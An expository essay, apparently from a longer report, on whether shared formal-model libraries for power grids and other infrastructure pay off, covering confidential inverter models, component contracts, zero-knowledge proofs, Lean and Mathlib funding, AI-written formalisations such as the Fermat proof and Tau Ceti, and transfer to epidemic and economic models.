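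AEMO's standards for the diagrams come close to what a formal modeller would want. Its *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) forbids black boxes within a diagram and requires the diagram to match the source code and to be detailed enough for an engineer to derive a linear model of how the plant responds to small disturbances. AEMO could in principle translate such a diagram into Lean and prove that the plant rides through a dip. But AEMC requires AEMO and the network companies to keep the information confidential, so neither could put the resulting component law in a public library.

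AEMO also specifies how accurate a model must be, which helps in checking validity but doesn't provide the bound a proof needs. One criterion requires a plant's measured power to differ from the simulation by no more than 10% of the total change in 95% of the samples taken while the plant is responding. In a two-second response sampled every millisecond, this doesn't limit the error in 100 of the 2,000 samples. The plant could be far from its model for a total of a tenth of a second, the length of the voltage dip in the example.

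The Australian rules therefore let the grid operator see how the models work, while most others can only run simulations with them. AEMC could have required full publication, which would have let anyone formalise the equations. But rival manufacturers could then have read them too, and some suppliers might have kept their newest designs out of Australia.

### What an attacker could learn from grid data

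Operators also have a security reason to keep site data secret. In the United States, FERC can restrict access to "critical energy infrastructure information," which includes design details that could help someone plan an attack. In 2015 Congress exempted this information from freedom-of-information requests.

In the three-bus grid, the fact that the triangle can deliver only 0.7 units after losing a line can be public, because it follows from textbook equations. An attacker would want to know that a particular town takes 0.9 units over such a triangle, and where the lines run. That is a good reason to protect site data and some system models, but not to restrict access to the equations that describe a power line.

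Inverter software is a harder case. Five manufacturers account for 83% of the inverter capacity in NERC's survey. If one of them sold inverters that all disconnect after the same unusual pattern of voltages, an attacker who read the equations might find the pattern and use it against many plants at once. Outside researchers could also find it and warn the manufacturer. Publication is safer only if the manufacturer and plant owners can fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, which may be difficult with thousands of installed devices.

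Secret site data hinders reuse less than secret component laws do. As with the water tank, a library can leave the site values as symbols for each operator to fill in privately. Outsiders can't confirm that the values satisfy a theorem's conditions, but the operator still saves the work of proving the theorem. Ofgem's decision to make companies publish data on local networks suggests that the balance of risks also differs between networks.

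### Why manufacturers share models but not equations

Firms often share things that make their products more useful. A good model makes an inverter more useful, because a developer who can't show how a plant will behave may not get permission to connect it. When AEMO consulted on its guidelines, it noted that several manufacturers had developed suitable models over the previous two years. Bosch Rexroth supplies Modelica models of its hydraulic products for a similar reason.

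A rival could use the equations inside the model to design a substitute for the inverter. Encryption lets the manufacturer supply the model as a complement to its inverter without revealing those equations. The protection is imperfect, and advice published by AEMC records a concern that third parties could work out the hidden information from an encrypted model's behaviour.

The argument that exclusive rights pay for expensive models is only partly true of inverters. AEMO's *Final Determination Model Guidelines* mentions costs of several tens of thousands of dollars, which it compares with the cost of a blackout that a poor model failed to predict. A manufacturer could recover that sum from inverter sales without charging for the model. Secrecy protects the much larger investment in the control design, so a grant for modelling costs would not persuade the manufacturer to publish the model.

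The argument is stronger for a firm that sells the model itself, such as the maker of a chemical-process simulator. If customers could copy the equations, they might stop paying, and nobody would then pay for improvements. In the invented example of the £6 million library, the vendor recovered its costs by charging a price that excluded the public health agency. A funder who wanted to open such a model would have to buy the rights or pay for a replacement.

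Firms are therefore likely to open up languages, connectors and textbook component laws, which make their products easier to use, but keep private the laws that reveal a product's design. That makes reuse more promising for freight and water networks, where much of the behaviour follows from public physics or simple rules, than for grids, which increasingly depend on inverters.

### Contracts that state what a component will do

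A library might not need an inverter's equations if the manufacturer published a component contract, which is a guarantee about how the inverter will behave as long as stated assumptions about its surroundings hold.

For the solar plant, the contract could be: if the voltage stays above half its normal value and recovers within 0.15 seconds, the plant delivers at least $s$ units afterwards. Suppose the plant delivers exactly $s$ and the generator supplies the rest of the town's 1.2 units. The flow on the direct line is

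$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1.2 - s) + \tfrac{1}{3}s = 0.8 - \tfrac{s}{3}.$$

This is within the limit of 0.7 whenever $s$ is at least 0.3, and the other two lines also stay within their limits. More power from the plant only reduces the flow on the direct line. The plant normally delivers 0.4, so the manufacturer only has to guarantee three-quarters of that and can keep every equation secret.

The engineer still has to prove that the voltage meets the contract's assumption. She can't do this with the DC model, which sets every voltage to 1, so she needs the full alternating-current equations.

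Combining several contracts requires more care. Suppose plant A promises to stay connected as long as plant B does, and B makes the same promise about A. If both disconnect at the same instant, neither has broken its promise, so the two contracts don't prove that either plant stays connected. One solution is for A to promise that if B has been connected up to now, A will stay connected for the next hundredth of a second, and for B to promise the same about A. If both plants start connected, they are still connected after the first hundredth of a second, so the promises apply again, and the argument repeats for as long as the assumptions hold.

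Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists as an open question whether researchers can combine safety proofs for components into a safety proof for the whole system. Researchers have made progress on special cases. The small-gain theorem that Doll and Shames formalised combines contracts that guarantee a limit on each component's gain. A 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list uses contracts to combine Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that show a system is stable.

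Contracts let teams share a limited amount of knowledge. Many teams could import from a public library a component law for any plant that delivers at least $s$ after a dip. But the law would cover only the conditions its author had thought of, and the guarantee would have to reflect the plant as installed. In NERC's survey, about two-thirds of the inverters' protection settings did not allow the equipment's full capability, so a guarantee based on what the equipment could do when it left the factory could be false for the installed plant.

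Someone also has to verify that the manufacturer's promise is true. A grid operator could sue the manufacturer for breaking it, but only after a blackout.

### Escrow and zero-knowledge proofs

Under an ordinary escrow agreement, a software company deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it to a customer if the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This protects a control room if it loses its supplier. Nobody else sees the code before the release, and usually only that customer sees it afterwards.

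Escrow would be more useful if the third party also proved that a model's equations satisfy its published guarantee and announced the result. AEMO already holds source code for many plants and might be able to do this in Australia. Outsiders would not see the equations, so their assurance would depend on how much they trust the third party.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust. It is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Applied to Lean, the statement is that a certain theorem has a valid proof, and the proof stays secret. The zkPi project at Stanford did this for part of Lean's language. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, in *ZKSMT*, built a related system for the kinds of formula to which questions about program safety often reduce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, then ran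 an existing checker for the full Lean language inside a zero-knowledge system and tried it on three very easy theorems:

| Theorem | Ordinary check in Lean | Time to make the secret version | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 15 minutes | 0.29 s | 4 KB |
| $n + 0 = 0 + n$ | 2.3 ms | 19 minutes | 0.27 s | 4 KB |
| $n + m = m + n$ | 2.6 ms | 16 minutes | 0.28 s | 4 KB |

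The file is small and quick to check, so a regulator could verify all 4 KB of it on a laptop. A final step of fixed size takes most of the time, and a harder theorem would not add much there. But the work before that step grew from 12 seconds for the first theorem to 120 seconds for the third, and a grid theorem that depends on large parts of Mathlib would take far longer.

A more basic problem is that these systems hide the proof but publish the theorem. A theorem about an inverter contains the inverter's equations, which are what the manufacturer wants to hide. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead publishes the specification and hides the system being checked. The owner first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the secret model without revealing it, so the owner can't later swap in a different model.

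The owner also publishes a certificate. To show that a restart routine never waits forever, for example, the certificate could give each state a whole number that falls with every step of waiting. The number can't fall below zero, so the waiting has to end. The cryptography then lets the outsider verify that every step of the hidden program follows this rule.

Berrang and colleagues built two versions and tested them on network protocols and a scheduler. The first accepts any finite system but handled only about 3,600 states within a two-hour limit. The second accepts only programs with linear rules over whole numbers. It handled a system of about two million states, taking 25 minutes to make the proof and three to check it. Neither version would work for a typical inverter model, in which voltages and currents change continuously. Berrang and colleagues leave such systems to future work,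 along with the problem of choosing certificates that don't reveal the model.

The cryptography also has to be free of bugs. Wang and colleagues recount how Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits found errors in Google's code and used them to make a proof that passed verification for an even better algorithm that didn't exist. A manufacturer could use a similar error to certify an unsafe inverter.

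Even if the code is perfect, the commitment ties the proof only to an undisclosed model. Ammann points out that people who rely on someone else's proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the actual system they are dealing with. An inspector would have to confirm that the installed inverter runs the committed program, and confirm it again after every software update.

If all this worked, an operator could use a secret inverter model with confidence that it met one published specification. A team outside the manufacturer would still need to see the equations to adapt the model to a new kind of battery, or to use it to find out why the plants near Odessa behaved as they did.

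## Who pays for upkeep, and whether AI makes shared libraries unnecessary

Even if a manufacturer published its inverter's equations, someone would have to keep the public copy correct as products and proof assistants changed, for as long as anyone used the library. Donors have funded some of the upkeep of Mathlib and Lean, mostly since 2023. Over the same period, AI has made formal proofs so easy to write that future users might prefer writing a new model to repairing an old one.

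### Why upkeep is harder to fund than creation

Donors have less to show for paying for upkeep than for a new library, because few people notice when a library works as well as it did a year ago. Grants also end, but the library keeps needing repairs. Because the library is open, users who never paid get those repairs too, so each of the four firms in the invented example could leave the maintenance to the others. Every new theorem adds to the upkeep, since it is one more thing to fix when a definition changes.

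Much of the funding for Lean-related work has gone to new projects and features. According to Imperial College London, EPSRC, a UK research council, agreed to fund Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem from October 2024. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to Mathlib and to the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* lists mostly additions as uses for the money, such as natural-language features for Lean and a wider range of mathematics for Mathlib.

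Paid staff still do a lot of the upkeep. Baanen and colleagues report that in the first quarter of 2025 three people, at least two of whom worked for the Lean FRO, worked through more than two-thirds of the notes left over from Mathlib's move to Lean 4. Every week a script counts the remaining shortcuts of this kind and posts the total to the community's chat. Baanen and colleagues warn that contributors then tend to fix what the script counts and may overlook other problems, such as folders that are no longer organised sensibly. A library of grid models would be especially prone to this, because a script that reads only code can't count the models that no longer fit the grid.

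Even the proof checker needs maintenance. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made Lean accept a short, false proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but anyone who relies on an older proof has to upgrade and check it again. In its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO promises a single command that will recheck a proof with several independently written checkers.

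### Who pays for Lean and Mathlib

The Lean FRO publishes a dated history of its gifts, though it seldom gives the amounts.

| Date | Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Simons Foundation International, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin | Founding the Lean FRO | Not stated |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Mathlib, through the new Mathlib Initiative | $5 million |
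| February 2026 | Harmonic, an AI company | Lean FRO | Not stated |
| 2026 | Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets | Projects in AI for mathematics | $13 million |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Lean FRO | Not stated |

Amazon's gift is the largest in the Lean FRO's history, so it presumably exceeds Gerko's $5 million. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* gives Amazon's reasons for funding a tool its competitors can also use. Amazon verifies several of its products with Lean, including the rules that keep customers' AI agents within set limits. Customers and regulators can inspect an open tool, and libraries written by outsiders make Amazon's later proofs easier. Like the national grid operator with seven applications in the invented example, Amazon has enough applications to gain from paying for upkeep even if no one else contributes.

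The founders of the Lean FRO gave it five years to make Lean self-sustaining, according to its *Mission* (2023). That period ends in mid-2028. In an earlier roadmap, the Lean FRO said it wanted to become a foundation like those that support Linux and the programming language Rust. It still depends on gifts, and two recent donors are companies that could lose interest if they moved to another proof assistant.

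Mathlib relies on both volunteers and paid staff. Nash explained in an online discussion (Nash, Tooby-Smith and Rothgang, 2025) that the Mathlib Initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, and in practice a group of people whose job is to help Mathlib and its maintainers. One of its senior managers, Adam Topaz, is also a university professor and a Mathlib maintainer, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*. The Initiative's *Roadmap* sets a September 2026 target of answering 90% of review rounds within a week. The Initiative's funding is for upkeep in the strict sense, and it arrived eight years after Mathlib began.

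ARIA has less time to find an equivalent. In May 2026, Ammann's revised thesis left open who would maintain the programme's tools after 2027. ARIA had already committed all its money for tools, and its remaining funds were for applications.

Lean also has supporters that a library of laws for components such as pumps and electrical transformers might not attract. AI companies train their models on Lean proofs, and many mathematicians enjoy writing them. The component library would probably need a large backer, as Lean has in Amazon. This could be a national grid operator, a large equipment maker, or a regulator willing to add the cost to everyone's bills.

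### What AI wrote in a few days, and what it imported

On the regeneration view, cheap AI will make stored libraries less important. Writing them has certainly become cheaper. Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, had an AI system formalise much of a standard topology textbook. It wrote about 130,000 lines in two weeks on a subscription that cost about $100, or less than a tenth of a cent per line. Much of this topology was already in Mathlib, so the experiment came close to demonstrating regeneration directly. By September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) was telling readers that they no longer needed to write Lean code themselves.

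That month Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of copies of its AI model Claude had written the proof over eleven days in August. People suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

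Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* credits three earlier projects that Claude built on. The proof imports Mathlib, its opening steps follow the plan of Buzzard's project at Imperial College, and 106 of its files are adapted from that project and from another called flt-regular. EPSRC and many volunteers supported this human work, which saved Anthropic some effort, though the company doesn't estimate how much.

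Claude's agents also needed to share work. In the first attempts, they lost track of what the others had done and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, stores each statement separately from its proof, and describes each statement in plain language so that other agents can find and reuse it. It was in effect a shared library, which would have been of little use to the agents if rewriting had always been easier for them than searching.

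Anthropic published the finished proof on GitHub. It announced the proof without mentioning a licence or a plan to merge the work into Mathlib, and it acknowledges that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". One probable reason is that Claude proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, so a mathematician who needs the general form of Ribet's theorem can't import it from this proof. Another probable reason is that the supporting lemmas, about 533,000 in total and roughly 18 for each main theorem, are each local to the proof that uses them.

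Buzzard nevertheless concluded that AI-written formal mathematics is now "robust enough to be built upon". His evidence is that AI wrote every layer of the proof, and the later layers rest on the earlier ones. This shows that Claude could build on its own work within one project, which is an easier test than whether strangers with different needs could build on it.

In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced something more like a library. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents formalised the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. The results in the Stacks Project depend on one another so heavily that Axiom was unsure at first whether formalising them would work. Axiom wants other AI agents to rely on this library when they write software or do science. The company evidently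 still sees value in keeping formalised mathematics, even though its agents can generate it so easily.

A large body of code isn't automatically a good library. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that produced ATLAS, about 500,000 lines of Lean drawn from 26 textbooks. Slides from the French computing network Groupe Calcul (2026) list turning ATLAS into reusable, Mathlib-style infrastructure as future work.

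### Tau Ceti, a library that AI writes and maintains

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched Tau Ceti in July 2026 to find out whether AI can do that work too. Mathematicians write roadmaps that specify which areas to formalise and how the parts should fit together. AI agents write all the code and review one another's contributions. People may report problems in the code, but the agents fix them.

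The reviewing agents follow published rubrics that people write and revise. Separate rubrics cover criteria such as correctness, generality and whether a contribution duplicates existing work. The agents are instructed to look for definitions that don't mean what their names suggest, and for theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions, such as a grid theorem that assumes a line is both connected and disconnected.

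Tau Ceti also funds its upkeep in an unusual way, through its contributors' own AI subscriptions. Contributors use these subscriptions to run a program that, by default, looks for maintenance and review work before starting new mathematics. They can change this setting, but the organisers discourage choosing only new work. Anyone who wants to add a theorem therefore usually pays for some upkeep first. Every hour, another program checks for a newer version of Mathlib, and agents fix whatever the update breaks in Tau Ceti.

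AI may make upkeep cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the computing, and the organisers admit that they don't really have a budget even for the first reviews. They have built a system to review every contribution automatically but have switched it off for now, so contributors run the reviews themselves. In the long run, they want the largest contributors to fund reviews of everyone's work, with either cash or computing time.

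Tau Ceti is closer to a public good than Anthropic's proof, because Tau Ceti's licence lets anyone reuse and modify its code. A finished proof can still need a lot of work before it fits into a library. Tau Ceti accepts at most 3,000 new lines per contribution, so the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even without its automatically generated boilerplate, would have to be split into 3,500 contributions, each reviewed separately.

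Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but doesn't submit its own material to Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may take something from Tau Ceti and rework it, and a maintainer then has to approve the result, as with any other contribution. AI-written work from Tau Ceti therefore reaches Mathlib only after at least two people have taken responsibility for it. Tau Ceti's organisers leave curating mathematics to Mathlib because they regard it as a human activity.

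### The £6 million library when writing is cheap

The hypothetical library cost £6 million to write and saved £1 million on each of twelve applications, before upkeep. If upkeep costs £2.5 million over the library's life, the net saving is still £3.5 million.

Suppose AI then cuts the cost of all writing to a tenth. The library now costs £0.6 million to write, but it saves only £0.1 million on each application, or £1.2 million in all. If people still do the upkeep at the old price, the library costs £3.1 million in total, which is £1.9 million more than it saves. The firms would do better to generate their own models and discard them after use.

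This assumes that nobody has to check the new models. Suppose instead that people review every model, and that using shared parts others have already examined saves £0.3 million of review per application. The library then saves £0.4 million per application, or £4.8 million in all, for a net gain of £1.7 million.

| Case | Writing the library | Upkeep | Saved on twelve applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
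| Before AI | £6m | £2.5m | £12m | gains £3.5m |
| AI writes, people do the upkeep | £0.6m | £2.5m | £1.2m | loses £1.9m |
| The same, and shared parts save human review | £0.6m | £2.5m | £4.8m | gains £1.7m |
| AI writes and does the upkeep, nobody reviews | £0.6m | £0.25m | £1.2m | gains £0.35m |

With upkeep at £2.5 million, the library breaks even if shared parts save about £160,000 of review per application. If AI cut upkeep below £0.6 million, the library would be worth having even if it saved no review.

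Even if AI makes models cheap to write, the firms still need to cooperate. When shared parts reduce review, a firm with three applications saves £1.2 million, but the library costs £3.1 million. At least three of the four firms would have to share that cost, most of which would now be for upkeep, the part that donors and customers find least attractive.

### Whether human review stays scarce

Some evidence suggests that AI can take over much of the reviewing. During the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude's agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that one of the company's Lean experts at first taught its agents what good mathematics looks like, and that they later developed taste on their own. Hong has a commercial interest in this claim, but the agents did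 keep 16 million lines of interconnected definitions consistent. ARIA is paying for tools that would point human auditors to hidden assumptions and counterexamples, so that a small team could supervise a much larger number of agents.

Tau Ceti's organisers write that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, even though the organisers have good reason to be optimistic about AI review. They expect trust to develop through reuse. They are also developing tools to help people audit long chains of definitions quickly, which would be unnecessary if AI review were already enough. This fits the view of Krippendorf and colleagues that AI is weaker at choosing definitions than at proving theorems.

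The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed so little human review partly because of a shared library. Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem that many people had examined, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement. Nobody had to read the other 13 million lines to know that the theorem was true. A newly generated grid model has no such reference, so people have to review the model itself. If its transformer law is wrong, every later proof will be about the wrong transformer. If a shared library contained a transformer law that experts had already examined, a program could compare the new model with it in the same way.

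Safety is another reason to keep people involved. If one AI wrote the world model and another approved it, engineers would still be trusting AI, only at an earlier step. Ammann accepts that how much work people can hand over depends on how aligned and reliable AI systems turn out to be.

The cost of upkeep and the value of shared review are also likely to rise and fall together, because much of upkeep is review. If people continue to review models, upkeep stays expensive, but sharing parts saves a lot of review. If AI becomes good enough to replace human reviewers, that saving disappears, but upkeep becomes cheap. In the invented example, the library is worth having in both cases.

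It loses money only if people carefully maintain the shared parts but using them saves little review. This could happen if firms that generate their own models skip the checking, which would make the models cheap but the safety proofs worth very little. It could also happen if almost all the review is specific to one site, such as checking whether the drawings match the equipment and whether the measurements are recent. This second possibility is the locality view, which faster AI writing does not refute.

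## How much carries over from infrastructure to harder domains

Writing models faster and funding their upkeep better would mainly help the industries that already use models of grids and reactors. Supporters of accumulation also hope that the same libraries will make it cheaper to model epidemics, biosecurity and economies. But infrastructure is an attractive place to start largely because it lacks the features that make those domains hard to model.

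In the 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application, most of which concern its value as a demonstration. For example, the problem should come in a range of sizes, from trivial to beyond current methods, and better control should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The domain should also be "known in principle", meaning scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should be more like "there's just a lot of moving parts". The domain should also be "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting state don't ruin the forecast.

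A power grid does well on both criteria. An epidemic does badly on the first, because most infections go unobserved when they happen and the spread depends on how people react. Weather does badly on the second when forecast more than a week or two ahead. Dalrymple still listed infectious disease, climate and weather as possible applications, so the criteria were only a guide.

These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they make it a poor test of what would happen in other domains. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: shared formal models work in every domain, only where the science is settled, or nowhere. A successful grid library would rule out the last possibility and so raise the probability that shared models work in every domain from a third to a half. It would not raise that probability further, because the library would also succeed if they work only where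 the science is settled. A funder would learn more from failure, since a method that doesn't work for grids is unlikely to work for epidemics.

### An epidemic, a DNA synthesiser and an economy

A better guide is to go through the four layers of a model and ask what a team in a harder domain could import.

| Layer of an infrastructure library | Epidemic | DNA-synthesis screening | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
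| General mathematics | Most of it | Little | Some, but not the theory of strategic choice |
| Component laws | The chemists' law of mass action, as an approximation | None | Conservation of goods |
| System models | Hospital supplies and power | Secure control software | Energy and freight sectors |
| Site data | Almost none | None | Some capacities and costs |

The epidemic column is more promising than it might seem. The standard simple model divides a population into the fractions who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). An infection turns one susceptible and one infected person into two infected people. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022), in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, calculate its rate with the law of mass action, which chemists use for two molecules that react when they meet:

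$$S' = -\beta S I, \qquad I' = \beta S I - \rho I, \qquad R' = \rho I.$$

Recovery has the same form as the reaction in the closed tank that Feyzishendi and colleagues studied. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the argument that proved the reactor's total is constant also proves that the number of infected people never exceeds the population.

A health minister needs a forecast of whether the hospitals will overflow, not that theorem. The forecast depends on $\beta/\rho$, the number of people each infected person infects at the start. If almost everyone is susceptible at first, the share of the population infected at once in this model peaks at 15% when the ratio is 2 and 30% when it is 3. A reactor library can't supply the ratio. The law is also less valid for people than for molecules, because molecules in a well-stirred tank meet at random, whereas people mostly meet the same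 few others and stay at home when they are frightened.

How much carries over to DNA synthesis depends on what an engineer wants to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues describe machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens as "low-hanging fruit". If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the engineer can prove from the program alone that it rejects every match. This proof needs no model of biology, and the most useful earlier work would be on secure software and hardware.

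Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much harder version, in which an AI accepts useful sequences and rejects any that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. That requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and the physical law for a power line is no help in building one. Customers may also try to evade the check, for example by splitting an order between suppliers so that none sees the whole sequence, and a proof about one machine would not cover this.

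A model of an economy could reuse the conservation theorems from a freight model, because payments balance in a similar way. But those theorems don't determine most of the interesting quantities, so someone still has to model how much households save when prices rise or how firms respond to a new tax. People may also react to the model itself. If a trusted model predicts a fuel shortage, drivers fill their tanks and the shortage comes sooner.

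Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of the world economy by hand, and suggest that machine learning or AI-written programs would have to help. Such a model could still use a library's mathematics, but its least certain parts would be new.

### How electrical circuits led to epidemic software

A team can also reuse an earlier project's language, proof methods and software, or hire the people who learned from it, without importing any of its models. This kind of transfer has already happened from circuits to epidemics. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, recounts how Brendan Fong, a mathematician studying electrical circuits, developed a general way to describe systems made by joining parts. Two circuits join at a shared terminal, where both have the same voltage. Two epidemic models can join in the same way at a shared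 population, such as the infected adults of one city.

Software developers had begun to implement this mathematics when COVID-19 arrived. In 2020 they extended their software to epidemic models that can be joined together, and used it to recreate part of the UK's main COVID model. Baez says this branch of the work is now applied mainly to epidemiology, although the researchers had expected it to help chemists prove theorems.

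The rules for joining parts carried over from circuits to epidemics, but the circuit laws did not, and the transfer took further work. Two epidemiologists who had helped run Canada's COVID modelling, Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li, pointed out that public health modellers more often draw stock-and-flow diagrams, which show groups of people and the rates at which they move between groups. They and the software's developers therefore built a second package, StockFlow. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on a simplified version of a Canadian COVID model.

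Those rules save work. Libkind and colleagues build a COVID model from three parts: one for vaccinated people, one for unvaccinated people, and one for vaccination and infection between the two groups. Different experts can revise different parts, and the software updates the equations for the whole model. It can also automatically divide any disease model by age, location or quarantine status, which other researchers had done by hand.

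Libkind and colleagues also use types, which are labels that restrict how parts may connect. In a malaria model, every population has the type "host" or "mosquito", so the software rejects a model in which a person turns into a mosquito. For models of ordinary infectious disease, another set of types guarantees that the total population stays constant. These checks fit Ammann's view in the revised ARIA thesis that the target of scientific modelling may have to shift "from correctness to consistency".

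A consistent model can still be badly wrong. When Libkind and colleagues fitted their vaccination model to five months of COVID data from the US state of Georgia, its estimate of the starting population was off by an order of magnitude. They present this as a reason to revise one of the model's parts, which their software makes easy. But type checking could not have revealed the error, and an AI controller relying on the model would have needed much more than consistency.

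The circuit example also weakens the case for funding infrastructure models as a route to harder domains. If languages and software are what carry over, a funder who mainly wants better epidemic models could fund them without first paying for a model of a power grid. Infrastructure would still be a good place to test the tools, because engineers can usually find out why a prediction failed there.

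### Joining two stability proofs

Theorems about how systems combine are the best candidates for reusable content because they don't depend on what the systems are made of. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026, funded by ARIA) proves rules for combining proofs about components into a proof about the whole. Each component has a contract, like those for solar inverters. The rules cover differential equations, machines that change in steps, and partially observed random processes. For differential equations, the rules also combine the energy-like Lyapunov functions used to prove stability.

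A medicine cupboard in a room is a simple case. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which the room differs from its target temperature, $y$ the same for the cupboard and $a$ the same for the air outside. The room drifts towards the outside temperature and the cupboard towards the room's. In suitable units of time,

$$x' = a - x, \qquad y' = x - y.$$

Use $x^2$ as the room's energy and $y^2$ as the cupboard's. Since $2xa \le x^2 + a^2$, and likewise for $xy$, two separate teams could prove

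$$(x^2)' \le a^2 - x^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (y^2)' \le x^2 - y^2.$$

An engineer who wants one proof for both might simply add these. The result is $(x^2 + y^2)' \le a^2 - y^2$. The $x^2$ terms have cancelled, so this inequality doesn't show that the room ever returns to its target. The room's entire decay has gone into paying for its effect on the cupboard. If she counts the room's energy twice, she gets

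$$(2x^2 + y^2)' \le 2a^2 - x^2 - y^2.$$

When the outside air is at the target temperature, $a$ is zero and the combined energy falls until both deviations vanish. Capucci and Myers track this margin with a quantity they call slack, and their rule gives a stability proof only if enough slack remains after the systems are joined. The calculation isn't specific to heat, so the same inequalities could describe a backlog at a port and the backlog it causes at a warehouse.

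In the cupboard example, influence runs only one way. Epidemics have loops, and malaria is a good example because people infect mosquitoes, which infect people. Libkind and colleagues give a standard model with $I_H$ infected people out of $H$ and $I_V$ infected mosquitoes out of $V$:

$$I_H' = ab\,\frac{I_V}{H}(H - I_H) - rI_H, \qquad I_V' = ac\,\frac{I_H}{H}(V - I_V) - gI_V.$$

Here $a$ is how often a mosquito bites, $b$ and $c$ describe how easily a bite infects the person and the mosquito, respectively, $r$ is the rate at which people recover, and $g$ is the rate at which mosquitoes die. Each half is stable by itself, because without new infections people recover and infected mosquitoes die.

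Over a long period, the number of infected people settles at no more than $ab/r$ times the largest number of infected mosquitoes. That ratio is the gain of the human half. The gain of the mosquito half is $acV/(gH)$. The small-gain theorem, which Doll and Shames formalised for controllers, requires the product of the gains to be less than 1:

$$\frac{a^2bcV}{rgH} < 1.$$

This is also the textbook condition for malaria to die out in the model, so an epidemiologist could import the theorem from control engineering unchanged.

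But she would still have to measure the biting rate, which the formula squares. Suppose a health agency estimates the product at 0.8 and uses that estimate to prove that the disease will disappear. If mosquitoes bite 20% more often than the agency thought, the product is about 1.15 and malaria spreads. When the product is above 1, the disease-free state is unstable, so no Lyapunov function can prove it stable. During a growing epidemic, the agency needs a different kind of guarantee, such as an upper bound on hospital admissions.

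Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to later work. Baez wrote in 2025 that nobody had proved theorems about how joinable epidemic models of the first kind behave over time, partly because few people had tried. AI could quickly produce such theorems, but it would not supply the values of parameters such as the biting rate.

### Allowing for everything people might do

Human behaviour is harder to measure than a biting rate. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to describe people by a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then confirm that the AI meets its specification for every behaviour in the set, so nobody needs to predict which one will occur.

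This works well if the set is small. Suppose an AI has to schedule a town's power generation an hour ahead, and a battery can cover a gap of up to 0.1 units between generation and demand, in either direction. If demand will be between 0.8 and 1.0, the AI can schedule 0.9 and the battery will cover any difference. That schedule is provably safe however much power people use within that range.

Now suppose that a new electricity tariff makes people's habits less certain, and the modeller widens the range to between 0.7 and 1.1. A schedule of 0.9 could miss by 0.2 at either end. A higher schedule would be worse if demand is low, and a lower one would be worse if demand is high. With demand between $l$ and $u$ and a battery that covers a difference of $r$, a safe schedule exists only if

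$$u - l \le 2r.$$

Here $u - l$ is 0.4, which exceeds $2r$ at 0.2, so no schedule passes. The verifier has made no mistake and will never approve an unsafe schedule, but the town needs electricity and has no approved schedule for supplying it.

The operator could buy a battery twice as large or let the AI decide more often. If demand never changes by more than 0.01 units a minute, a schedule based on a fresh measurement every ten minutes can be wrong by at most 0.1 units, and the original battery is enough. This is easy on a grid because operators can measure demand almost instantly and respond within minutes.

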